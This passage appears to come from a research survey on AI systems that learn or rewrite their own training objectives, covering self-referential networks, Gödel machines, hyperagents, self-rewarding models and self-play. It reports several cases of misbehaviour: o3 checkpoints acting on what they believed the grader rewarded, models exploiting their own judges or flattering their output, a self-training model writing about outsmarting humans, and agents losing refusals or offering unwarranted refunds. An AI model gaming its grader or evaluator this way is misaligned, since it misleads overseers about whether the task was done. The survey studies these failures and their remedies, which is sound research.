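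The strongest recent evidence is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended task behave the same whenever the grader rewards the right thing. To tell them apart, the researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic documents to make them believe that the grader rewards something that conflicts with what users or developers want. They tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On coding and alignment tasks, the checkpoints often did what they believed the grader rewarded, and this became more common as training went on.

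A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to hack rewards served as a check on the method. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model.

These results count against a strong reading of Turner's 2022 claim, because the o3 checkpoints often acted on what they believed the grader rewarded, even when that went against what users or developers wanted. The results don't show whether the models valued approval for its own sake. A model might treat the grader as the best authority on what the task requires, or favour the grader out of habit. Turner's own test is also stricter, since it requires the system to prefer reward to completing the task in over 70% of cases and to try to influence the reward signal itself.

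### Tests that separate means from goals

Nobody can tell whether an agent is following the learned objective or the designers' score as long as both lead to the same behaviour. Four kinds of intervention can make the two lead to different behaviour.

| Intervention | Expected if the objective is only a means | Expected if it has become a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the outer loop, then all learning | The agent pursues the objective only where that raises the score | The agent steers towards it anyway, by a new route if necessary |
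| Change the meta-objective | Behaviour follows the new score | Behaviour stays with the old objective |
| Lengthen training | The objective loses influence once it stops helping | Its influence persists or grows |
| Move the agent | Behaviour follows the designers' score in the new setting | Behaviour follows the learned objective |

Researchers stop the outer loop whenever they train new agents with a finished rule, so stopping it alone reveals little. Stopping the agent's learning as well is more informative. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states a system steers towards from the measure of success that shapes it. Both operate while the system is learning, but only the steering remains once training ends. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) froze agents and their learned rewards after successful runs on Atari games. The agents tended to choose the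 actions with the higher learned reward, but they had trained on a mixture of that reward and the game's score, and the test did not put the two in conflict. The CoinRun agents had also stopped learning when they ran past the coin, so something in the trained network was directing them to the end of the level.

A habit can persist after its reward is gone without being a goal. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts how several versions of ChatGPT came to mention goblins and gremlins excessively. According to OpenAI, a reward model meant to produce a "Nerdy" persona had scored such outputs higher, and the company then used outputs from the trained models to fine-tune new ones. The habit would count as a goal only if it involved some steering, such as changing the subject to bring up goblins.

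Changing the meta-objective and then retraining mostly tests whether an agent can still learn. Disco103's agents recovered when the rewards changed sign, and Zheng and colleagues' agents recovered when A and C swapped values. Both recovered because the learned function took the designers' reward as an input. The o3 experiment comes closer to testing a goal because it changed what the model believed about the score. The model's behaviour often followed the changed score, which is a bad sign here because it suggests that the model was tracking the grader when it should have been tracking the people the grader stood in for.

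Longer training has had different effects in different systems. The loss evolved for the hopping robot ruined its performance in longer runs, which means the agent was following the learned loss at the expense of the designers' score. In Ackley and Littman's populations, selection for the inherited evaluation weakened over time. In the o3 run, the influence of the grader's preferences grew.

Learned rewards have transferred fairly well to new settings. Sorg and colleagues evolved one reward in a world with a dark room, where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, and another in a world with a strong fan. Both rewards penalized places where the bird's predictions tended to fail. When the researchers swapped the rewards, the bird ate 0.0896 worms per step in the dark-room world and 0.0782 in the windy one, about as many as with the rewards evolved there (0.0895 and 0.0806). With the designer's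 reward, it ate 0.0138 and 0.0335. Trained agents have transferred much less well, as in CoinRun. The comparison is not quite fair, because Langosco and colleagues chose changes that would separate the reward from its proxies, while a penalty for unpredictable places was useful in both of the bird's worlds.

None of these experiments trains an agent on a learned reward, freezes the agent, and then puts that reward in conflict with the designers' score. The world with food and water would suit this test. One could use the best internal reward to train a neural-network agent that sees both food and water, stop all learning, then move the water and change the rules so that thirst no longer prevents eating. If the agent stopped drinking, its behaviour would be following the designers' score. If it kept walking to the water's old corner, it would have a habit. If it found the water in its new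 place and drank while there was food to eat, avoiding thirst would have become a goal.

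## Systems that modify their own learning rule

Every search described so far used an improvement process that stayed fixed. DiscoRL's rule got better over billions of steps, but the hand-designed outer loop that found it did not change. Researchers could build another loop to improve that one, but then the new loop would be the fixed part. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this regress to argue for systems that can modify how they improve.

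The argument's premises are that a learning procedure changes only if something changes it and that, in a stack of separate levels, each level changes only the one below. A finite stack therefore has a top level that nothing changes, and nobody can build an infinite stack. The top level keeps whatever blind spots and inefficiencies its designers gave it.

A fixed top level limits how the system searches for and judges changes, which may slow progress or leave some improvements out of reach. It does not cap the quality of what the lower levels produce. For example, the rule that Oh and colleagues discovered in 2020 beat the kind of algorithm used to find it.

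Self-reference avoids the regress by dropping the second premise, since the procedure that makes changes can also change itself. But a top level both proposes changes and decides which ones to keep. A system could take over all of the proposing and still have its designers' target built into how it decides what to keep.

### Networks that rewrite their own weights

In *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993), Schmidhuber described a recurrent network that can read and change all of its weights while it runs. Each connection has a binary address. Some of the network's outputs spell out an address, and the weight stored there appears at a special input. Other outputs spell out an address $m$ and give a number $\Delta$ to add to the weight at that address:

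$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \Delta\; g\big(\lVert \text{adr}_{ij} - m\rVert^2\big).$$

The function $g$ is 1 when the addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so the network can change one weight at a time. Ten outputs are enough to address 1,000 connections. The weights that produce $m$ and $\Delta$ have addresses too, so the network can also change how it updates its weights.

The paper is a thought experiment, with no trials. A network with random weights would make random changes, so it needs starting weights that already use these abilities well. Ordinary gradient descent finds those weights by minimizing the network's total squared error over all training sequences.

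Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, made the idea practical by changing the whole matrix at once. For each input $x$, the matrix $W$ produces an output $y$, two vectors $k$ and $q$, and a number $\beta$, then updates itself:

$$y,k,q,\beta = W\phi(x), \qquad W \leftarrow W + \sigma(\beta)\,\big(W\phi(q)-W\phi(k)\big)\otimes\phi(k).$$

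Here $\phi$ turns a vector into positive numbers that add up to one, and $\sigma(\beta)$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The outer product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a matrix of changes. The update moves $W$'s response to $k$ towards its response to $q$. Since $W$ itself produced $k$, $q$ and $\beta$, each change to $W$ also affects later updates.

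Irie and colleagues compared the self-referential network with DeltaNet, in which a separate matrix with fixed weights writes the changes. The networks saw a few labelled pictures from five new classes and then had to classify another picture. On photographs, both got 47.0% right with one example per class. With five examples, the self-referential network got 61.4% and DeltaNet 62.7%. In a harder test, the pictures switched partway from handwritten characters to photographs. After the switch, the self-referential network scored 53.3% and DeltaNet 50.4%. The ability to change how it adapts may therefore help a network a little when the task changes. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later used the same kind of matrix to learn methods for continual learning.

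Neither design escapes the regress, because a fixed rule, gradient descent, still sets the starting weights. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, also showed that a large enough network with fixed weights and a memory can imitate any self-referential network by storing and updating that network's weights in its memory. As long as an outside optimizer chooses the starting values, self-reference adds nothing to what a network can compute, though it may make the network easier to train.

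### The success-story algorithm

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner that does without an outside optimizer by modifying its own policy and undoing changes that do not raise its rate of reward. The learner has a single life, and learning uses up time like any other action. Before each modification, it saves the old policy. At each evaluation, the success-story algorithm compares the reward per step since the latest surviving change with the reward per step since the surviving change before it. If the rate has not risen, the algorithm restores the policy saved before the latest change and then checks the previous surviving change in the same way.

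If $R(t)$ is all the reward up to time $t$, and the surviving changes date from $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_n$, then after an evaluation

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_n)}{t-t_n}.$$

Suppose a learner has 100 points at step 1,000, when it changes its policy, and 190 points at step 1,600, when it changes its policy again. At step 2,000 it has 230 points. It has earned 0.10 points per step since the later change and 0.13 since the earlier one, so the algorithm undoes the later change. The earlier change survives because 0.13 is higher than the learner's lifetime average of 0.115. A change also gets credit for rewards that came after later changes, so it can survive because it made later learning better.

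In one version, the policy is a set of probabilities for choosing simple instructions, such as adding two numbers. A special instruction raises one of these probabilities by 15%. The learner chooses this instruction using the same probabilities, so it can change how it modifies itself. Another instruction lets the learner postpone the next evaluation of its changes until a chosen number of further rewards has arrived, but the learner cannot alter the comparison used in that evaluation.

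Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a maze in which the learner had to reach a growing set of goals. The learner searched for short programs that led to each goal and made the instructions in successful programs more likely. The algorithm undid unhelpful changes, which cut the total search from 1.82 million steps to 0.87 million. Only 63 changes survived to the end, compared with 996 without the algorithm. Some changes had made the learner too specialized in the shortest program for the fifth goal. After the learner went a long time without reward, the algorithm undid some of these changes, and the learner found the sixth goal sooner. A fixed formula made the changes in this experiment, so the results support undoing changes but don't show that the learner improved its own way of learning.

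In a single lifetime, the system also gets only one measurement of each change. A good change can look bad because the tasks became harder afterwards, and the system can keep a useless one because results happened to improve.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, replaced this measurement with proof. A Gödel machine starts with a program for solving problems and another that searches for proofs. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function $u$, such as expected future reward. The machine looks for a rewrite of its code together with a proof that

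$$u(\text{switch to the rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching}).$$

When the machine finds a proof that a rewrite has a higher value than waiting, it runs the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher. The value of waiting includes the value of any better rewrite that the machine might find later. If the axioms are consistent, switching is therefore better, as measured by $u$, than continuing to look for an alternative.

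The proof must also account for every later self-modification that the rewrite would lead to, so no separate level is needed to check whether the machine is getting better at improving itself. Schmidhuber describes all the meta-levels as "collapsed into one". This design is the most complete answer to the regress argument.

The machine can change its utility function, but only if it proves that the new one is better according to the old one. It might, for example, adopt a formula that is quicker to calculate and leads to the same choices. Since the proof also covers later changes, the original function constrains all later versions of the machine. Although the machine can rewrite its code almost without limit, its designers' target is better protected than in any other system described here. This protection also applies to a badly chosen target. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment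 where the most rewarding behaviour is to repeat a single pleasurable action forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to repeat the action faster.

The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. It also has to ignore others that it can't prove are improvements in the time available. The time limit is probably more serious, because researchers usually adopt a new learning method after testing it, without proving that it will do better on future tasks. Zhang and colleagues consider the approach impractical.

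### Fitness monotonic execution

Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted a system that needs neither proofs nor an outside optimizer. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, gives more computing time to networks that perform better:

1. Start a collection with one self-referential network that has random weights.
2. Pick a network from the collection, favouring those with a higher average reward.
3. Run it in the environment for 1,000 steps, during which it acts and rewrites its own weights.
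4. Add the resulting network to the collection and return to step 2.

Chance in the networks' actions and in the environment produces the variety to select from.

The networks have to be self-referential because nothing else would set their weights. Self-reference requires parameter sharing, which means using the same numbers in several operations. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 1,024 weights but produces only 32 numbers at a time, so it can't compute a separate change for each weight without reusing some numbers. The outer product does this by turning two lists of 32 numbers into 1,024 changes.

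The first test was a choice between two levers, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the system had a network that always chose the better lever. Hill climbing, which used the same kind of selection but added random noise to the weights, did equally well. When the levers swapped at random times, the networks learned to switch, but only if they received the reward as an input.

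On Cartpole, where a cart has to balance a pole, self-modification improved faster than hill climbing with tuned noise. Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that selection had favoured networks that were better at improving themselves. But the experiment does not rule out that changes made by outer products work better than random noise from the start. The best policy balanced the pole for about 100 steps, while common versions of the task last 200 or 500, so this is an early demonstration. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also leave open whether their selection procedure is a minimal meta-optimizer after all.

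### Hyperagents

Zhang and colleagues use programs instead of weight matrices. A hyperagent is a Python program that calls a language model whose weights stay fixed. Its task agent does the task, and its meta agent edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent had access to earlier programs and their scores, and a one-sentence instruction to modify any part of the code.

The system keeps every working program in an archive. It chooses which to modify next with a probability proportional to

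$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the program's score, $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the top three scores, and $n_i$ is the number of working programs already made from it. This favours high scores and neglected programs.

Hyperagents build on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own code and keeps changes after testing them, without requiring proofs. People wrote the step that determined what this agent should improve, and the agent could not change that step. On a coding benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's had risen from 0.142 to 0.307.

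The other two main tasks were predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, and writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. The agents had to write rewards that made the robot walk forwards during the search, and raise its body as high as possible in the final test. The table gives final test scores, with medians of five runs for the search methods.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
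|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with the meta agent fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without the archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

Hyperagents clearly beat the versions with a fixed meta agent or no archive. But the starting program scored zero on paper review only because its answers were in the wrong format, and accepting almost every paper would have scored about 0.5. The fixed meta agent was also very weak. The hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is a fairer comparison, and hyperagents were not significantly better than it. This suggests that the system can replace a person's work on the meta level, but not yet that it does this work better.

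The best evidence that the agents got better at self-improvement comes from moving the evolved meta agents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. Zhang and colleagues kept each meta agent fixed and let it make 50 rounds of changes to a task agent. The original meta agent's best task agents had a median score of 0.0, compared with 0.630 for evolved hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The evolved meta agents had added tools to track scores across versions and record what had worked.

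The advantage shrank in longer runs in which the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from the transferred programs scored 0.640 and those that started from the original program scored 0.610, which is not a significant difference. Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

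The hyperagents could not change the evaluator, the task data, the language model, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the formula for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts partly to prevent the agents from gaming the evaluation, as programs in other searches had done. In a side experiment, agents started with random parent selection and could rewrite the rule. Average test scores were 0.428 with random selection, 0.491 with the agents' own rules and 0.532 with the hand-written formula, but the differences were not significant.

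### EvoX

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *EvoX*, keep two separate levels. In the lower one, a language model writes candidate programs, and a search strategy decides which earlier programs it sees and what kind of change to request. The upper level replaces the strategy when progress stalls. It scores each strategy by

$$J = \frac{(s_{\text{end}}-s_{\text{start}})\,\log(1+s_{\text{start}})}{\sqrt{W}},$$

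where $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the best program scores before and after a period of $W$ attempts. A language model then writes a new strategy, using the records of earlier ones.

On a task of filtering a noisy signal, EvoX began with random choice and then tried refining only the best program, which did not help. Next it combined programs that were good at different things, such as smoothness and quick response, which produced the largest gain. It later switched to bolder redesigns and finally to small adjustments. The final score was 34% higher than with random choice throughout. On 172 programming problems, EvoX's median score was 75.5 out of 100, compared with 56.2 for the best of three other open systems given the same number of attempts.

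The formula for $J$ shows how a fixed top level can preserve its designers' limitations. A strategy that raises the best score from 0 to 50 gets $J=0$, because $\log 1=0$, while one that raises it from 50 to 51 gets a positive score. EvoX can't correct this. It still performed very well, so a fixed top level isn't necessarily what limits a system over 100 attempts.

### What decides which changes survive

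None of these systems lacks a criterion for good changes:

| System | What it can change | What favours some changes over others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-referential weight matrix | All its weights | Training error, through the starting weights |
| Success-story algorithm | Its policy and how it modifies it | Reward per step |
| Gödel machine | All its software | Proof of higher utility |
| Fitness monotonic execution | All its weights | Average reward |
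| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | Benchmark scores |
| EvoX | Programs and search strategy | The evaluator's score, and progress in it |

Self-reference answers the regress argument for proposing changes but not for judging them. Suppose a system can also rewrite its criterion for judging changes. If the old criterion has to approve the new one, as in a Gödel machine, the original target still governs the change. If another criterion has to approve it, the regress starts again. If nothing has to approve it, the system can really replace its standard of success, but there is no reason to expect the new standard to be better in any sense its designers would recognize.

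The strongest reply is that a fixed criterion may hardly restrict what emerges. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed AI-generating algorithms, which would learn as much as possible of what general AI needs, including network architectures and learning algorithms with their losses, and would generate their own training environments. Clune argued that learned solutions have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones, for instance in computer vision, and expected the same to happen to architectures and learning algorithms. Generating environments was the least developed part in 2019, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes research on it as very sparse.

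Clune also argues that such a process has already worked once, because Darwinian evolution is a simple algorithm and it produced the human mind. As Turner pointed out, evolution also left people with goals other than having descendants. Clune expects different runs of an AI-generating algorithm to produce very different kinds of intelligence, including alien cultures. On this view, it matters little that the top-level criterion stays fixed, because that criterion leaves almost everything about the resulting minds open.

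Evolution's criterion stays the same when people choose to have no children, because genes still spread by being copied. The new goals are in the organisms that evolution produced, and a trained agent could likewise acquire a terminal goal without a self-modifying learning rule. Evolution's success is also weak evidence about how often such a process works, since observers would exist only on a planet where it succeeded. Clune acknowledges that evolution took an enormous amount of computation.

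Evolution also differs from these systems because nobody chose reproduction as a target. Organisms that copy themselves more become more common without anyone scoring them. The hyperagents that could rewrite the parent-selection rule came closest to this. The newest program chose the parents for the next round and did not have to consider their scores, so a rule that favoured its own descendants could have spread even if they did badly on the benchmarks. Instead, the rules that Zhang and colleagues describe favoured high scores and gave bonuses to neglected programs. The language model that wrote them probably treated higher scores as the goal, so the designers' target still influenced selection after the code stopped enforcing it.

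## Safety risks when AI systems generate their own training objectives

A system can end up with incentives that nobody approved even if it does not modify itself. An outer loop, or a model that scores its own answers or sets its own tasks, can reward behaviour that the designers never asked for, even when every formula involved looks reasonable.

### Incentives that only the outer loop can see

Suppose a news recommender is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, such as by driving away readers whose tastes are hard to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases where an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. It calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the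 incentive did not exist. A recommender that learns only from the current click cannot connect today's article with next month's audience, so its incentive to change the audience stays hidden. But an outer loop that compares recommenders after they have run for a while can respond to that incentive.

To test this, the researchers had an agent play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

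| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earned the agent half a point more in the current round but a full point less in the next. The agent's discount factor was 0, so its objective included only the immediate reward, and the designers wanted it to defect. An agent that learned to cooperate was responding to an incentive outside its objective.

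Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of agents from the best 20%, then randomly changes the learning rates. They scored each agent by its reward on the last step of the interval, so the measure of success had not changed. Yet large populations often learned to cooperate. A steady cooperator gets 0 per round and a steady defector gets −0.5, so population-based training tends to copy the cooperators.

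The same thing happened in a prediction task. The model had to predict two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other less variable at the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error but lowered later errors. Models trained with gradient descent alone did not learn to do this, but models trained with population-based training often did.

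Q-learning can also reveal such an incentive without an outer loop. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last move, so in its experience cooperation tended to coincide with higher rewards.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, runs several copies of the environment and moves each agent to a different copy at every step. The next agent to arrive then collects the benefit of a cooperative move, so cooperating no longer helps an agent against its rivals. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% in one setting with ten agents.

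Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices affected users' interests and loyalty. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, which suggests stronger learners are more prone to it. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation.

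The researchers programmed the simulated users to change, so the result is evidence that an outer loop can amplify such changes, not that real users would change as much. Most of the searches described so far use tasks that restart, with no lasting audience to influence. The risk is greater when an outer loop scores systems that people already use.

### Self-rewarding language models

A model can also influence its training by acting as the judge. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, gave an early demonstration with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta:

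1. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade answers, chosen to agree with human rankings.
2. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
3. The model being trained wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each answer three times, from 0 to 5.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a preference pair, and DPO trained the next model on these pairs.
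5. The new model then wrote and graded the answers for another round.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Second | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Third | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Yuan and colleagues hoped that a judge that kept improving could eventually surpass the human data it started from. Training on grading examples raised the judge's agreement with human rankings by 13.6 points, from 65.1%, but two rounds of self-reward added only 3 points. The answers also became more than twice as long, which may explain part of the rise in win rate, since judges tend to favour longer answers. The researchers themselves preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts. They did no safety tests and left open whether reward hacking could occur.

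### How self-scoring collapses

Longer training runs have since shown that a model can learn to exploit a reward based on its own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each mathematics problem. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, accuracy on unseen problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree with the majority.

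Training a model on its own majority votes can make it worse well before that point. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, continued training will tend to eliminate the right one.

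Rewarding a model for its own confidence causes a different failure from majority voting. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that confidence rewards concentrate the model's output on a few tokens, which also harms its performance on coding and general knowledge. Collapse under majority voting mostly corrupts the final answer and has little effect on other tasks. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only one tested model, a small one specialized in mathematics, stayed stable in long training with majority voting, and it collapsed when rewarded for its own confidence.

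Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, explain why a judge that learns along with the model is especially risky. Their reward is the share of items on a checklist that the judge marks as satisfied. If the same parameters $\theta$ produce both the answer $y$ and its score $R_\theta(y)$, the expected score can rise in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R_\theta(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta R_\theta(y)\big].$$

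The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second makes the judge give higher scores, and it is zero when the judge is a separate model. In a test of following instructions, self-judging lowered the model's accuracy from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues attribute the decline to a judge that approves almost everything. When the judge was a fixed copy of the starting model, accuracy was still 73.8% after 200 steps. A fixed weak judge therefore did not improve the model, but it did little harm. This kind of collapse is possible because the judge changes during training, a feature that Yuan and colleagues saw as an advantage.

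A model can collapse even when it does not score itself. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a model that improved at coding and then lost the ability to write correct programs. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that this model's reward came from a genuine check of correctness, and that penalties for moving away from the earlier model did not prevent the collapse. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, however, training on the true answers kept improving the model after the self-scored run had collapsed, so self-scoring was the likely cause.

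Some research is more favourable. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers theoretical guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) explains when majority votes can replace verified answers. The second paper still describes when training without labels works as an open question.

### Remedies that bring in outside information

The best-supported remedies give the training process some information that the model cannot change. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. This preserves the gains but leaves the reward as exploitable as before. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to make its evaluator accept wrong solutions, and supplying true answers for 1% of the prompts prevented this collapse.

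Dash and colleagues trained their model to judge labelled examples and its own recent answers correctly, took several votes per item, and penalized approval of items in answers that had failed overall. Accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps, an improvement on 73.9%. However, a larger outside judge brought the model to 85.0% in a longer run, and an exact rule-based checker brought it to 88.9%.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that learned to praise its own output to get a higher score from its judge. The developers based part of the reward on fixed rules, which such praise could not affect.

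Another proposal, Meta-Rewarding, has the same model write answers, judge them, and judge its own judgements. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) presents it as a remedy for a judge that stops improving. Meta-Rewarding may catch careless grading, but having the same model judge its own judgements adds no new information about what a good answer is.

### Absolute Zero and tasks that nobody chose

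A reliable check on a model's answers does not determine which tasks the model practises. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model invent programming tasks and solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing. For example, the model may see the program and the output and have to find an input that produces that output. Python runs the programs and checks the answers, so the model cannot simply declare its answers correct.

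If the model solves a task in a share $p$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if } 0<p<1,\\ 0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1.\end{cases}$$

Zhao and colleagues write that this reward favours tasks of moderate difficulty, but it is highest for tasks that the model almost always fails. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875 and four successes earn it 0.5. A task that the model solves only by a lucky guess can therefore earn a high reward. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites later work that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a task generator that hacks its reward. It also cites a finding that the filter on generated tasks matters more for stability than the reward design.

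The method still raised average performance on code and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4, starting from a coding model with 7 billion parameters and a single trivial example program. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain came from letting the model solve its own tasks, since training it to propose better tasks added only 1.4 points in a test on a related model.

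The reward for proposing tasks does not depend on what a program is about. Zhao and colleagues blocked some Python packages that could damage the computer, but otherwise a task only had to run, give the same output twice and be hard enough. During training, a Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment" and acknowledged that they had not addressed how to manage such systems safely. One strange passage is weak evidence that the model had such a goal, but it was a good reason to test the trained models for safety.

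### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, without an attacker or deliberately harmful data. The table compares models before and after Absolute Zero training. It gives the percentage of safe responses to two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and the percentage of requests for malicious code that the models refused.

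| Starting model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Of 160 requests for malicious code, the smaller coding model refused 50 before training and one afterwards. Shao and colleagues point out that safety declined even when the self-generated tasks contained nothing explicitly harmful, probably because coding practice rewards working answers and never rewards refusals. Extra safety training afterwards raised the 7B general model's HarmBench figure from 59.5 to 62.75, still below its original 64.0.

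*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) started with models that refused 96 to 99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of Absolute Zero or another self-training method, they refused about 70 to 75%, and the pattern was similar across three model families. The drop could come from the self-chosen tasks, from further training in general, or from both. A comparison with equally long training on human-chosen coding tasks would show how much the choice of tasks matters.

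Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer and builds its own curriculum from its recent failures. The share of risky tasks in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. For tasks involving phishing websites, the share rose from 18.2% to 71.4%.

An agent can also pick up a bad objective without any change to its weights. In a customer-service simulation, an agent stored its past actions and the ratings they received. It granted one unreasonable refund, got a high rating, and began offering refunds far too readily. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds, then changed abruptly. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the rate of such behaviour across several models from 71.8% to 51.4%.

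### Inspecting a learned rule

If people can read an objective, they can catch some faults before training, such as DiscoPOP's initial push towards rejected answers or the missing minimum in EvoMU's best loss for the 5% task. No one can read Disco103's weights this way. But a readable formula helps only if someone does the calculation correctly, and the DiscoPOP and EvoMU papers both misinterpret parts of their own formulas.

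Some faults also come from how an objective interacts with the outer loop, rather than from the objective's formula. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, the agent's objective was its immediate reward, and the outer loop copied agents with higher rewards. A reviewer who read the two separately would probably have approved both.

The tests by Krueger and colleagues avoid this problem because they apply to the whole training procedure, so they work equally well for a formula and a neural network. The environments are simple enough that any response to the hidden incentive should be clear. But the tests cover only incentives that someone thought to build in, and context swapping largely passed both tests before failing in the recommender.

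Neural learning rules with memory, such as Disco103, are harder to test thoroughly because a short test may miss what they do late in training. If a formula performs as well as a network, the formula is the safer choice because anyone can check it easily. Researchers still need to test the models trained with either kind of rule.

### Current practice at AI companies

According to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 used "only high-level human input" to train a model that outperformed one recently published in *Science* and was 100 times smaller. Training a model usually involves choosing a loss, so Mythos 5 can probably do that too. The result does not show how Anthropic sets the objectives for Claude itself.

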